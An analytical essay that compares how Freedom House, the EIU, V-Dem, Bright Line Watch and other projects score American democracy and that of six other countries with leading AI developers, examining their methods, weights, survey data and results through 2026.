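Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2026) name about two-thirds of the analysts and 20 of the 28 advisers, but not the countries they worked on. Anonymity probably protects some analysts who live under repressive governments. It also prevents readers from learning who scored the United States, or whether that person has strong political ties. The same page lists Google and Meta, two major AI developers, among the donors. Freedom House says donors do not influence the content, and none of the 25 questions is about AI companies.

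In consensus scoring, a review meeting can correct a careless analyst, and comparisons with other countries help keep standards consistent. But this method has a different weakness, because the meeting produces a single number with no margin of error and no record of who disagreed. If the analyst proposed a 1 and the advisers wanted a 3, readers would see only a 2. Staff also attend every year, so if their standards shifted, many scores could shift at once. The main safeguard, according to Freedom House's *FAQ*, is that analysts must tie every proposed change to real events. Freedom House also cites this rule as part of its answer to the charge of bias.

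### The EIU's 60 indicators

The EIU rates countries on 60 indicators in five categories (Axios, *Global democracy score hits historic low*, 2025). Each indicator is a question with two or three answers, worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point. The EIU converts the points in each category to a scale from 0 to 10, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the five categories.

A country needs more than 8.00 to count as a "full democracy." A score above 6.00 and up to 8.00 makes it a "flawed democracy," and the two lower classes are "hybrid regime" and "authoritarian regime." The American scores are:

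| Category | Indicators | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral process and pluralism | 12 | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.17 |
| Functioning of government | 14 | 7.50 | 6.43 | 5.71 |
| Political participation | 9 | 7.22 | 8.89 | 8.89 |
| Political culture | 8 | 8.13 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Civil liberties | 17 | 8.24 | 8.53 | 8.24 |
| Overall | 60 | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

The categories have equal weight but different numbers of indicators, so a full point on a political culture question changes the overall score by 0.25, while a full point on a civil liberties question changes it by 0.12. As a result, the question of how many citizens would like a strong leader who bypasses parliament and elections counts about twice as much as the question of whether the state uses torture, for no obvious reason.

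Many of the more heavily weighted answers come from opinion surveys, mainly the World Values Survey, a large international study of public attitudes. Surveys supply most of the answers on political culture and participation, and a few on government and civil liberties. When a country has no recent survey, the EIU uses results from similar countries or its analysts' judgment.

There is a reasonable case for using surveys, because analysts cannot observe public attitudes directly and a democracy whose citizens no longer believe in it may be easier to dismantle. But people can distrust a government for good reasons, autocrats can be popular, and surveys also pick up moods that have little to do with institutions. Denmark rose from seventh to third place in the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2025*, which attributes the rise to greater public confidence in the government, partly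 because Danes rallied around it during the dispute with the United States over Greenland. Canada gained 0.40 points, partly because Canadians felt more in control of their lives and approved of their new prime minister, Mark Carney. The EIU suggests that Trump's hostility may have helped to unite people in both countries, which would mean that American pressure raised their democracy scores.

### Why the United States became a "flawed democracy" in 2016

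The EIU's score for the United States fell from 8.05 in 2015 to 7.98 in 2016, just below the threshold for a full democracy. When it published the score, the EIU said that Trump's election that November had not caused the downgrade. It cited polls showing that Americans' trust in their government, elected representatives and political parties had been falling for decades, and argued that Trump had benefited from this distrust rather than caused it. Trump did not take office until January 2017, so his actions as president could not have affected the 2016 score.

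The arithmetic supports the EIU's account, but the change was small. The only category score that changed was functioning of government, which fell from 7.50 to 7.14, or half a point across its 14 indicators. The United States had been only 0.05 above the threshold for a full democracy, so losing half a point out of 60 was enough to change its label. France has also crossed this threshold several times, most recently upward in 2025. It is true, as often stated, that the United States has been rated a flawed democracy since 2016, but this is weak evidence that anything important changed that year.

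### What the EIU changed in 2025

The 2025 decline was larger and had different causes. About 70 percent of it came from the score for functioning of government, which fell from 6.43 to 5.71, its lowest since the index began in 2006. The Economist Intelligence Unit attributes this fall to less transparency and a less effective civil service. It cites large cuts to federal staff and programs with almost no public debate, the loss of experienced prosecutors and FBI agents, and foreign policy decisions made without first briefing senior members of Congress. The fall therefore seems to reflect analysts' judgments about the government's conduct more than public mood.

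The civil liberties score fell from 8.53 to 8.24. The reasons include the use of troops in domestic law enforcement, criminal cases against Trump's opponents, and an attempt to reduce the military rank and pension of Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy officer, after he and other Democrats reminded service members that they should not obey illegal orders. Courts blocked this attempt, and the EIU credits the courts more generally with keeping the overall decline to 0.2.

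Converted back into points, the American decline in 2025 was 1.5 points out of 60, with one point lost for functioning of government and half a point for civil liberties. That is a small change for a report whose foreword describes American democracy as "moving decisively in the wrong direction." The civil liberties score is the same as in 2015, which is hard to reconcile with the abuses the EIU lists. Questions with only two or three possible answers probably cannot capture much of the damage the report describes.

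Political participation has also held the overall score up. The participation score rose from 7.22 in 2015 to 8.89, and without that rise the overall 2025 score would be about 7.32. Turnout was 66 percent in the 2020 presidential election and 64 percent in 2024, both very high by American standards. An engaged public is good for democracy, but people may also vote and protest more because they think democracy is in danger, which would raise the score and partly hide the erosion they are reacting to.

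The EIU discloses less about its scoring than Freedom House does. It refers to a network of 400 analysts without saying who rated the United States. The public report gives category scores but not the answer to each question, and the EIU sells the complete analysis to subscribers. Readers can work out how many points a category lost but usually have to guess which answers changed.

### Harsher scores from smaller teams

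The Century Foundation, a progressive American think tank, reached a much more severe result with a rating designed only for the United States. Its Democracy Meter has 23 questions worth 100 points in total. The Century Foundation's *Century's New Democracy Meter Shows America Took an Authoritarian Turn in 2025* reports these scores:

| Category | Maximum | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State institutions | 30 | 22 | 10 |
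| Nonstate sectors (media, civil society, business, universities) | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| Rights | 25 | 19 | 15 |
| Elections | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 57 |

In the Century Foundation's *United States Democracy Meter 2025 Scoring*, the score for the executive fell from 9 to 3 out of 10, which accounts for half of the points lost in state institutions. The executive received one point out of four for staying within constitutional limits and none for keeping partisan tests out of the civil service, where the country had a perfect score for 2024. The score for Congress fell from 7 to 4 out of 10, for the judiciary from 3 to 2 out of 5, and for grand corruption from 3 to 1 out of 5. The election score did not change, because the states run American elections and the administration had not been able to change the rules.

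The choice of weights explains little of this decline. If the four categories counted equally, the total would still have fallen from 79 to 60. The result depends mainly on the individual scores, which Nate Schenkkan assigned using criteria he also designed. Other experts at the foundation assessed his scores and a panel of three staff members confirmed them, but no one outside the foundation had to agree.

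Schenkkan also scored 2024 in late 2025, when he already knew what had happened next. The foundation says it tried to keep later events out of the 2024 score, but hindsight is hard to remove. Some explanations contain judgments that many Republicans would dispute, such as calling several cabinet nominees "clearly unqualified."

The scale also covers only one country, so there are no scores for countries such as Hungary or France to compare with the American one. The foundation nevertheless compares its 57 with V-Dem's American score for 1966, as if the two scales were equivalent. V-Dem's American score for 2025, published later, was 0.57, but the match is a coincidence because the questions and weights are so different. Both projects also found severe damage to the checks on the president and no change in elections, which is more informative than the matching scores.

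The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research organization, has also rated the United States harshly in its Polity dataset. Polity scores countries from −10 to +10 based on how leaders gain power, what constrains them and how open political competition is. A country needs at least 6 to count as a democracy. The United States scored 5 at the end of 2020, while Trump was trying to overturn his election defeat, and 8 for 2021.

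Such a large rise in one year suggests that Polity was recording a political crisis more than a lasting change in institutions. Its scale has few components and is applied by a small in-house team, so rescoring one or two components can move a country across the threshold. The scale also doesn't measure how many people have the right to vote, so Polity classes the United States as a democracy for much of the period before the Civil War, when millions of Americans were enslaved.

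## Bright Line Watch: repeated surveys of political scientists

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists from Dartmouth College and other American universities, surveys political scientists several times a year. Its ratings can therefore show more precisely when a decline happened than those of V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit, which each publish one American score a year. Respondents rated American democracy at 67 out of 100 in November 2024, 53 in April 2025 and 60 in July 2026.

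Bright Line Watch ran its first survey in February 2017, a few weeks into Donald Trump's first term. According to its *Our Work*, the group invited 9,820 political science faculty at 511 American institutions, and 16 percent replied. Since May 2017 it has asked political scientists to rate the performance of American democracy from 0 (least democratic) to 100 (most democratic). It has asked the public the same question in a parallel survey since September 2017. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) covers the July 2026 round, which surveyed 568 political scientists and a representative sample of 2,750 Americans.

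V-Dem relies on about five country specialists for each of its surveys. Bright Line Watch has a hundred times as many respondents, but they come from many subfields, and some may know no more about American courts than other well-read people do. A sample this large keeps random error small but does not correct errors that most political scientists share. Those who worry about democracy may also be more likely to reply. Bright Line Watch collects no demographic data on the experts, to protect their anonymity, so it cannot weight their answers and reports a plain average.

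### The expert ratings since November 2024

| Survey | Expert rating |
|---|---|
| November 2024, after the election | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 58 |
| February to March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

Twelve of the 14 points were lost between the first two surveys. V-Dem and Freedom House recorded a decline for 2025 as a whole, so only a more frequent survey could show that most of it came at the start of the year. However, Trump had been in office for only a few weeks in February 2025, so the rating of 55 probably reflects what experts feared he would do as well as what he had already done.

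By July 2026 the rating had regained half the loss. It was the highest of Trump's second term and statistically no different from the lowest of his first, 61 in October 2020. It was still below the lowest rating under Joe Biden, 66 in November 2021.

Bright Line Watch surveyed another 492 political scientists on October 3–17, 2026. In introducing that survey, Bright Line Watch (2026) still says the ratings partially rebounded in late 2025 and 2026. The experts responded more than two weeks before the midterm elections, so their answers do not reflect the results.

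Forecasters had expected the rating to fall again by the end of the year. On Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, the summer forecast was 51, which would be a record low. Two AI forecasting systems, Mantic and FutureSearch, each predicted 56. A year earlier, such forecasts had been too low. Metaculus users had predicted 50 for the end of 2025 and Mantic 52, but experts surveyed in late December and early January gave an average rating of 60.

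That winter survey also shows how hard it is to explain small movements. On January 3, 2026, while it was still open, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that Congress had not approved. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that experts who replied after the raid gave an average of 56, four points below those who replied before it. The raid may have reinforced concern about unchecked presidential power. But experts rated it a less serious threat to democracy than many other recent events. Those who replied in the four days between the raid and the survey's close may simply have differed from those who replied earlier.

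### What a rating of 60 means

The scale does not come with a definition of democracy. Each expert decides what democracy requires, and how much weight the courts should have relative to elections or the press. To give the numbers some meaning, Bright Line Watch has also asked experts to rate other countries:

| Country | Expert rating |
|---|---|
| Canada | 88 |
| United Kingdom | 83 |
| Poland | 63 |
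| Mexico | 60 |
| Israel | 49 |

The American rating for July 2026 is therefore level with Mexico's and more than 20 points below Britain's. The experts rated the other countries in April 2025, though, and might rate Poland or Mexico differently today.

Experts also rated three invented countries from short descriptions of their elections, courts, prosecutors, media, official statistics and civil service. The descriptions did not include labels such as "strong democracy." Experts gave one country, a model democracy, 93 and another, an *illiberal democracy*, 47. The illiberal democracy holds regular elections, but opposition campaigns have worse access to venues and the media. Its courts are only partly independent and seldom overturn the government's decisions. The United States, at 60, is much closer to the illiberal democracy than to the model one.

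The public uses the scale differently from experts. Democrats gave the model democracy only 79 and Republicans gave it 68, so the same number can mean different things in different groups. In early 2026, experts rated the United States at 57 and Democrats rated it at 45, but Democrats also gave the invented countries lower ratings. The two groups largely agreed on where the United States stood relative to those countries. Experts placed it about 22 percent of the way from the illiberal democracy to the model democracy, and Democrats placed it about 17 percent of the way. Republicans rated the United States at 64, four points below their score for the model democracy.

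An average can also hide disagreement. An average rating of 60 could come from experts who all chose numbers near 60, or from two equal camps at 40 and 80. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) reports that experts' ratings varied more for the United States than for the invented illiberal democracy. This may be because American institutions are performing unevenly, or because experts disagree more about a real country than about an imaginary one.

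The overall rating also cannot show which institutions have changed. On September 10, 2025, an attacker shot and killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk while another Bright Line Watch survey was under way. The overall expert rating did not change measurably, but the share of experts who thought the government was effectively preventing political violence fell from 52 to 29 percent.

### Ratings of separate democratic principles

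Bright Line Watch found that decline because it also asks about specific principles, such as whether the government leaves journalists alone. Experts say whether the United States meets each principle fully, mostly, partly or not at all. In September 2025, each expert judged nine of the 35 principles, chosen at random. That gave about 180 answers per principle and a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points.

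Between November 2024 and September 2025, the share of experts who thought the country fully or mostly met the standard fell significantly on 20 of the 31 principles in both surveys. Three of the largest falls were:

| Principle | November 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies do not monitor, attack or punish political opponents | 68% | 7% |
| Government does not interfere with journalists or news organizations | 76% | 23% |
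| Government protects unpopular speech and expression | 81% | 30% |

V-Dem's experts also recorded a steep fall in freedom of expression in 2025. The agreement makes both findings somewhat more credible, but they are not fully independent, since both groups consist largely of academics who followed the same events.

Expert ratings of two principles had recovered somewhat by February and March 2026. The share of experts who thought the judiciary effectively limited the executive rose from 18 to 32 percent, perhaps because the Supreme Court had ruled against Trump's tariffs. The share who thought officeholders were not using the military for political ends rose from 20 to 45 percent, after the National Guard withdrew from several cities.

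The experts can also reassess elections at any time, whereas V-Dem's American election scores for 2025 still describe the 2024 vote. In July 2026, 81 percent thought elections were free of pervasive fraud, and 82 percent were confident that votes across the country would be counted as voters intended that November. Sixty percent thought all adult citizens had an equal opportunity to vote, but only 25 percent thought all votes had an equal impact, and only 4 percent thought district boundaries did not systematically favor a party. Much of the concern about district boundaries predates the redistricting that began in the summer of 2025, since that last figure was already only 8 percent in April of that year.

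### Regime type now and in 2032

In July 2026 Bright Line Watch also asked respondents to choose the best description of the American political system, and asked experts how likely each description was to fit the country in 2032:

| Description | Experts, 2026 | Public, 2026 | Experts' mean probability for 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on those in power | 3% | 16% | 24% |
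| Free and fair elections, only moderate checks | 55% | 36% | 41% |
| Unfair, tilted elections, weak checks | 41% | 34% | 27% |
| Leaders who cannot be voted out and face no real checks | 1% | 14% | 8% |

The third description resembles what political scientists call *competitive authoritarianism*, a system in which opposition parties can run for office but the government has tilted the contest in its favor. Two in five experts therefore judged the United States less democratic than V-Dem does, which still classes the country as an electoral democracy.

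That comparison is problematic because each answer combines a judgment about elections with one about checks on power. An expert who thinks elections are fair but checks are weak has no suitable option. Some of the 41 percent may have chosen the third description mainly because of their views of Congress and the courts.

On average, the experts put the chance of tilted elections or worse in 2032 at 35 percent. Seventy percent of them still think the most likely outcome is free and fair elections with strong or moderate checks. These figures are compatible because an expert who thinks free elections are likely can still see a serious risk of losing them.

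The experts' expectations depend heavily on who wins the presidency in 2028. They expect to rate American democracy in 2032 at:

- **72** if a Democrat wins
- **67** if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins
- **49** if a Republican with Trump's endorsement wins

A rating of 72 would be the highest since 2017, and 49 would be the lowest. The two Republican scenarios are 18 points apart, while the Democrat and the Republican without Trump's endorsement are only five apart. The experts fear Trump's movement much more than the Republican Party as such. Their past forecasts have tended to be too pessimistic, so the 49 in particular may be too low.

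### How partisans rate democracy

Since 2017, supporters of each party have rated American democracy higher when their own party held the White House. The gap between the parties averaged eight points in Trump's first term and six under Biden. In Trump's second term it grew to a record 18 points in February and March 2026, when Republicans gave an average rating of 64 and Democrats 45. By July, the Republican average had fallen to 59 and the Democratic average had risen to 50, narrowing the gap to about eight points.

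Surveys by Pew Research Center show a similar pattern. The table gives the share of each party's supporters who were very or somewhat confident that the next national election would be conducted fairly and accurately:

| Survey | President | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Trump | 75% | 46% |
| August 2022 | Biden | 46% | 81% |
| July 2024 | Biden | 47% | 77% |
| July 2026 | Trump | 55% | 58% |

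The latest figures break with the pattern because Republicans were no more confident than Democrats with a Republican in office. Bright Line Watch found the same change. Between early 2026 and July, the share of Republicans confident in the national vote count fell from 70 to 58 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 55 to 66 percent. Only 25 percent of Republicans thought elections were free of pervasive fraud, half the share in February 2025. Trump had kept repeating unsupported claims of fraud, and Democrats looked increasingly likely to win back Congress. Confidence may depend on who people expect to win as well as on who is in power.

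Local politics seems to have a similar effect. In states where Republicans had tried to redraw congressional districts mid-decade, 70 percent of Democrats and 85 percent of Republicans were confident in their state's vote count. In states where Democrats had tried it, 90 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans were confident. Redrawing districts does not change how officials count ballots, so many people were probably judging the count by whether they trusted the party in charge.

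Partisans also rate past years differently in hindsight. Democrats now rate American democracy in 2020 at 60, although they rated it only 52 at the time. They now rate 2024 at 52, compared with 62 at the time. In hindsight, Democrats see almost no decline since 2024, although their earlier answers show a steep one. Republicans' ratings of past years are closer to those they gave at the time.

The public ratings are therefore a poor measure of institutions. They are more useful for tracking whether each side accepts the system, which matters because democracy depends on losers accepting defeat. There is some recent good news on this. In States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, conducted after the 2026 midterms, more Americans were confident that elections were free, fair and secure than at any point since the 2024 presidential election cycle.

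### The Democracy Threat Index

In December 2025 Bright Line Watch and Metaculus launched the US Democracy Threat Index, a set of 39 yes-or-no questions about events that would harm democracy. Forecasters estimate the probability of each event for 2025–2026 and again for 2027–2028, and the most accurate share $10,000 in prizes. Because the questions have precise criteria, the index depends less on general impressions than a 0 to 100 rating does.

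In its report on the July 2026 surveys, Bright Line Watch counted 37 events for 2025–2026, after Metaculus had withdrawn two flawed questions. Eleven of the 37 had already occurred, four of them before the index began:

- At least ten people affiliated with the president received pardons or commutations.
- The White House directed agencies to target three or more prominent critics of the president.
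- The government opened formal investigations of at least five leading universities.
- The government tried to revoke a naturalized citizen's citizenship over later conduct.
- Senior Justice Department officials overrode normal procedures to pursue an opponent or critic of the president.
- They also did so to protect the president, his family or his allies.
- A federal court held part of the executive branch in contempt.
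- Congress passed new limits on early voting, absentee voting or voter registration.
- Two or more judges or legislators were victims of murder or attempted murder.
- A cabinet agency awarded a company a benefit worth over $100 million after at least $1 million went to a group linked to the president.
- A senior military leader joined an election campaign within six months of active duty.

The tally gives the last event, Nancy Lacore's candidacy, the same weight as a finding of contempt against the executive branch. Lacore, a former vice admiral, filed to run for the House of Representatives too soon after leaving active duty. The attacks on judges and legislators are also different in kind, because the question covers only attackers who do not work for the state. Nobody has kept the same tally for earlier presidencies, so it is hard to tell how unusual a count of eleven is.

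Whoever chooses the questions can also shape the result. The essay *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* raises this as a remaining risk and asks whether Bright Line Watch is nonpartisan. A group that worries about Trump might write questions that fit his known behavior and overlook harms that another president would be more likely to cause. But the questions are public, so critics can at least point to any they think are unfair.

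Forecasters expect many of these events to happen again. For 2027–2028, Metaculus users put the chance of another round of pardons for allies at 95 percent and of another contempt finding at 75 percent. They see a 45 percent chance that an official will direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order, while AI systems and experts, after a correction for their usual pessimism, put it between 11 and 24 percent.

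Bright Line Watch also separates attempts from successes. If the Justice Department announces an investigation or prosecution of a prominent Democrat in 2027–2028, experts estimate a 79 percent chance that charges follow in the first such case, but only a 7 percent chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. Raters disagree about whether failed attempts count as erosion, and separate estimates let readers decide for themselves. A prosecution can damage democracy even without a conviction, because the cost and fear of a trial may discourage other opponents.

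### Judges, lawyers and law professors

In February and March 2026, Bright Line Watch and UCLA School of Law surveyed 21 federal judges, 113 elite lawyers and 193 professors at top law schools about the rule of law. UCLA Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) describes the results, which the researchers published in May. The judges had all served for more than ten years, and presidents of each party had nominated about half of them. Most of the legal experts considered themselves legal liberals, and only three of the judges (14 percent) considered themselves legal conservatives.

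These experts rated the rule of law lower in 2026 than in 2015, 2017, 2020, 2021 or 2024. UCLA Law describes 2026 as the lowest point in at least a decade. The experts rated the earlier years from memory, so hindsight could have made the decline look larger or smaller, though legal experts may remember the past more accurately than the public does.

The agreement across ideological lines is more convincing. Ninety-four percent of the legal experts, and 73 percent of the legal conservatives, considered Trump's second term more threatening to the rule of law than his first. But 85 percent of the conservatives had confidence in the Supreme Court, compared with 12 percent of liberals.

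Eighty percent of the legal experts said federal officials often failed to comply with court orders. That suggests a more serious problem than V-Dem's fairly small decline in judicial constraints does, although a large majority can agree that a problem exists without considering it severe. The experts also saw courts imposing real limits, with 65 percent calling the Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's tariffs an extraordinary or serious benefit to the rule of law.

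The survey also covered the experts' own working lives. Nearly half of the judges, about ten people, were concerned about being harassed if they ruled against the government. About one in five of the elite lawyers said fear of action by the administration had affected their firms' decisions about whom to represent. If that is common across the profession, some people who want to challenge the government in court will struggle to find a lawyer, and their cases may never reach a judge.

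## Scores of the other democracies with leading AI developers

Of the seven other democracies arguably near the AI frontier, only the United Kingdom is on V-Dem's list of autocratizing countries for 2025. The scores of Canada, France, Germany and Japan have changed little in ten years. South Korea's score fell and then recovered, and Israel lost its classification as a liberal democracy in 2023.

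The V-Dem scores below come from Nord and colleagues, with one standard deviation as the margin of error. V-Dem marks a change since 2015 only if the score has moved by at least 0.05 and the two years' confidence intervals do not overlap. Freedom House's scores for France and Germany come from its own listings. Its score for Canada comes from *Finland Flourishes As Freedom Flounders In The 'Land Of The Free'* (2026), its score for Japan from Taiwan News (2026), and its score for Israel from Surf Wiki. The EIU's public report for 2025 gives exact scores for only some countries, so several EIU scores are from 2024.

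| Country | V-Dem LDI, 2025 | Change in LDI since 2015 | Freedom House, 2015 | Freedom House, 2025 | EIU, 2015 | EIU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.74 ± 0.05 | within uncertainty | 99 | 97 | 9.08 | 9.08 |
| France | 0.80 ± 0.05 | within uncertainty | 91 | 89 | 7.92 | just above 8.00 |
| Germany | 0.78 ± 0.05 | within uncertainty | 95 | 95 | 8.64 | 8.73 |
| Israel | 0.59 ± 0.06 | within uncertainty | 80 | 73* | 7.77 | 7.80* |
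| Japan | 0.73 ± 0.05 | within uncertainty | 96 | 96 | 7.96 | 8.48* |
| South Korea | 0.74 ± 0.06 | significant rise | 83 | above 81 | 7.97 | 7.75* |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 ± 0.05 | within uncertainty | 95 | low 90s* | 8.31 | 8.34* |

*Score for 2024.

### Germany, Japan and Canada

Germany is the steadiest of the seven. Freedom House gave it 95 for both 2015 and 2025, and V-Dem puts its liberal component at 0.97, the fourth highest in the world. Germany fell three places in the Economist Intelligence Unit's (EIU) 2025 ranking because other countries improved, while its own score did not change. The EIU sees risks ahead because far-right parties are gaining support and the agreement among mainstream parties to keep them out of power is under strain.

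Japan has the same Freedom House score as ten years ago, and its EIU score has risen by half a point, which moved it from "flawed democracy" to "full democracy."

Canada's EIU score is also the same as in 2015. It fell in 2023, when polarization rose and confidence in government institutions declined, but a gain of 0.40 points in 2025 more than reversed that loss. Turnout in the April 2025 election was 69 percent, the highest since 1993. The EIU also cites better handling of past corruption scandals and the improved public mood after Mark Carney's election. A rating that relies heavily on surveys can fall and recover like this without much change in the country's laws.

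V-Dem nevertheless classes Canada as an electoral democracy and Japan, which has a slightly lower LDI, as a liberal one. Canada's liberal component is 0.87, above the 0.8 required for a liberal democracy, so it must have fallen short on predictable enforcement of the law or on access to justice. Nord and colleagues mark the classification as uncertain and note that Canada could belong in the higher class. Given Canada's other scores, the label is weak evidence of a problem with its democracy.

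V-Dem also tracks countries that are at least halfway to qualifying as autocratizing. There were 24 of them in 2025, including Spain, Portugal and Iceland. Canada, France, Germany, Israel and Japan were not among them.

### France and the 8.00 line

France has repeatedly crossed the EIU's line between "flawed" and "full" democracy. It was below the line in 2015, above it in 2019, below it in 2020 and 2021, above in 2022 and 2023, and below again in 2024, with a score of 7.99. In 2025 it moved back up.

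The EIU attributes France's latest rise mainly to personal freedoms returning to their level before the pandemic. Half a point on one of the 17 civil liberties questions would have been enough to change France's label, because it adds about 0.06 to the overall score and would lift France from 7.99 to 8.05. France stayed in 26th place in the ranking.

The other ratings have also changed little. Freedom House has lowered France's score by two points in ten years and did not lower it in 2025. V-Dem ranks France ninth in the world, the highest of the seven, although its classification as a liberal democracy is also uncertain.

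France's score has remained stable despite its turbulent politics. President Emmanuel Macron called an early election in 2024 that left no party with a majority, and parliament then brought down two prime ministers within a year. A parliament that can remove a government holds the executive to account. Unstable government can make a country harder to run without making its leaders less accountable, and a democracy rating should distinguish between the two. The 2027 presidential election may be a harder test, since the far right led the polls for it when the EIU published its report.

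### Why V-Dem lists the United Kingdom as autocratizing

The United Kingdom is one of ten countries that V-Dem newly identified as autocratizing in 2025, but V-Dem measures its decline from 2020, with the first fall in 2021.

V-Dem declares an episode only once a country's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has fallen by 0.1 in total, and then dates it back to when the falls began. Britain crossed that threshold with the 2025 data. Its EDI is now 0.77, so it must have been about 0.87 or higher in 2020.

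Nord and colleagues say the decline came largely from freedom of expression and the media, which have fallen to their lowest level in decades. They name two indicators in particular:

- **Freedom of academic and cultural expression**
- **Media self-censorship**, meaning journalists avoiding subjects the government considers sensitive

Each has fallen by at least half a point since the episode began, on scales that mostly run from 0 to 4.

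V-Dem's formula gives a rough estimate of how far Britain's whole freedom of expression sub-index has fallen. The estimate assumes that Britain scores 1 for both suffrage and elected officials and about 0.95 for both clean elections and freedom of association, and that freedom of expression caused the entire decline in the EDI. The sub-index would then have fallen by about 0.17, to a little over 0.7, roughly the American level for 2025 (0.73).

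The checks on the British government look much healthier, with a liberal component score of 0.90, the same as Japan's and far above the American 0.75. V-Dem reports nothing in Britain comparable to Congress's failure to restrain the president, so the British case does not look like executive aggrandizement.

Nord and colleagues list dozens of events behind the American scores but none behind the British ones, which makes the British decline hard to check. The most prominent recent dispute over free speech in Britain concerns Palestine Action, a protest group that the government banned under terrorism law in July 2025. Police then arrested more than 2,000 people, most for holding signs supporting the group. Those arrests may have affected the 2025 score, but they came too late to explain a decline that began in 2021.

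The other ratings offer only limited support for V-Dem's. Freedom House has also lowered Britain's score since 2015, but by only a few points, and the country remains far above the threshold for "free." Britain's EIU score hardly changed between 2015 and 2024. In 2025, 19 of the 21 countries in Western Europe kept or improved their EIU score. Bright Line Watch's experts rated Britain not far below Canada.

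Even V-Dem's own data are ambiguous, since neither the British LDI nor the EDI is significantly lower than in 2015. There could still be a significant decline since 2020 if the score was a little lower in 2015 than in 2020, or if the 2015 estimate was less certain. But the result depends on the starting year, and V-Dem uses the year just before a decline begins, which makes the decline look as large as possible. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators make a similar criticism in their commentary on the report, calling the start and end points of these episodes "in many respects arbitrary."

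V-Dem and Freedom House have both lowered Britain's scores for freedom of expression, so it has probably declined somewhat. The evidence for a broader erosion of British democracy is weak. The label "autocratizing" has been applied to both Britain and the United States, but the changes in the two countries differ greatly in speed and kind.

### South Korea before and after martial law

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. They impeached him later that month. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and voters elected an opposition politician, Lee Jae-myung, in June.

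The ratings date South Korea's decline to different years. V-Dem recorded a decline under Yoon that ended in 2023, the year before martial law. By 2025 the EDI had risen again by 0.075 to 0.1, which puts its low point at roughly 0.72 to 0.75. South Korea is now the country closest to joining V-Dem's list of democratizers, one year after V-Dem listed it as an autocratizer.

The EIU lowered South Korea's score from 8.09 to 7.75 for 2024 and reclassified the country as a "flawed democracy." South Korea was not among the seven countries whose EIU class changed in 2025, so it kept that label. Its Freedom House score for 2025 was higher than the United States' 81, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*, so it was probably close to the 83 South Korea received ten years earlier.

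The difference between the V-Dem and EIU scores reflects the dispute over whether failed attempts count as erosion. Sending soldiers to parliament is an extremely serious act for a president, but parliament, the court and the voters each did what a democracy needs them to do. A rater who looks mainly at how institutions perform could reasonably see strength in that.

South Korea's LDI is significantly higher than in 2015, when Park Geun-hye was president. Lawmakers impeached Park too, after a corruption scandal and mass protests, and the court removed her in 2017. Comparing only 2015 with 2025 would suggest steady improvement, but the score rose, fell and rose again. The country has removed two presidents by legal means in eight years, which suggests that its checks work but are needed unusually often.

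### Israel's loss of the liberal democracy label

In January 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu's government proposed to give politicians more control over judicial appointments and to limit the courts' power to overturn laws and government decisions. Hundreds of thousands of people protested. In July, parliament passed one part of the plan, which stopped courts from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. The Supreme Court overturned that law in January 2024. In March 2025, parliament passed another law, which gives politicians more influence over judicial appointments and takes effect after the next election.

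V-Dem moved Israel from liberal to electoral democracy for 2023, mainly because of laws becoming less transparent and predictable and the government's attacks on the judiciary. The 2025 scores fit that explanation. Israel's liberal component score is 0.85, still above the minimum for a liberal democracy, so the country must be falling short on predictable enforcement of the law or on access to justice. V-Dem marks the classification as uncertain, as it does Canada's.

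Israel's LDI of 0.59 is the lowest of the seven and close to the US score of 0.57. But it is not significantly lower than in 2015, and V-Dem does not list Israel as autocratizing. Much of the gap between Israel and the other six therefore predates the judicial dispute.

Freedom House shows a clearer decline for Israel, from 80 for 2015 to 73 for 2024. The EIU shows no decline, perhaps because very high political participation has kept the score up, as it has in the United States. The protests against the judicial plan could have supported the score even as the plan was weakening the courts.

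All these scores also depend on where the raters draw the border. V-Dem rates the West Bank and Gaza separately from Israel, at 0.11 and 0.06, and Freedom House gives the Gaza Strip 2 out of 100. Israel's score therefore covers institutions accountable to Israeli citizens and leaves out millions of Palestinians who live under Israeli military control and cannot vote in Israeli elections. Separate scores make sense for comparing political systems, since the Palestinian territories also have their own authorities. But Israel's score is too high as a measure of whether its government is accountable to everyone it has power over.

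### India as a boundary case

India has one of the world's largest AI workforces and is a huge market for American chatbots, but V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2017. (One passage in the 2026 report calls India an "electoral democracy," which contradicts the report's classification table.) India's LDI has fallen by 0.31 since 2008, to 0.26, the third-largest of the current declines that did not follow a recent period of democratization. Nord and colleagues cite pressure on the media, harassment of critical journalists, and attacks on civil society and the opposition under Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Freedom House lowered India's score from 77 for 2015 to 62 for 2025 and rates it "partly free." The EIU still considers India a flawed democracy, but lowered its score by 0.33 in 2025, to 6.96, because of electoral violence and uneven law enforcement.

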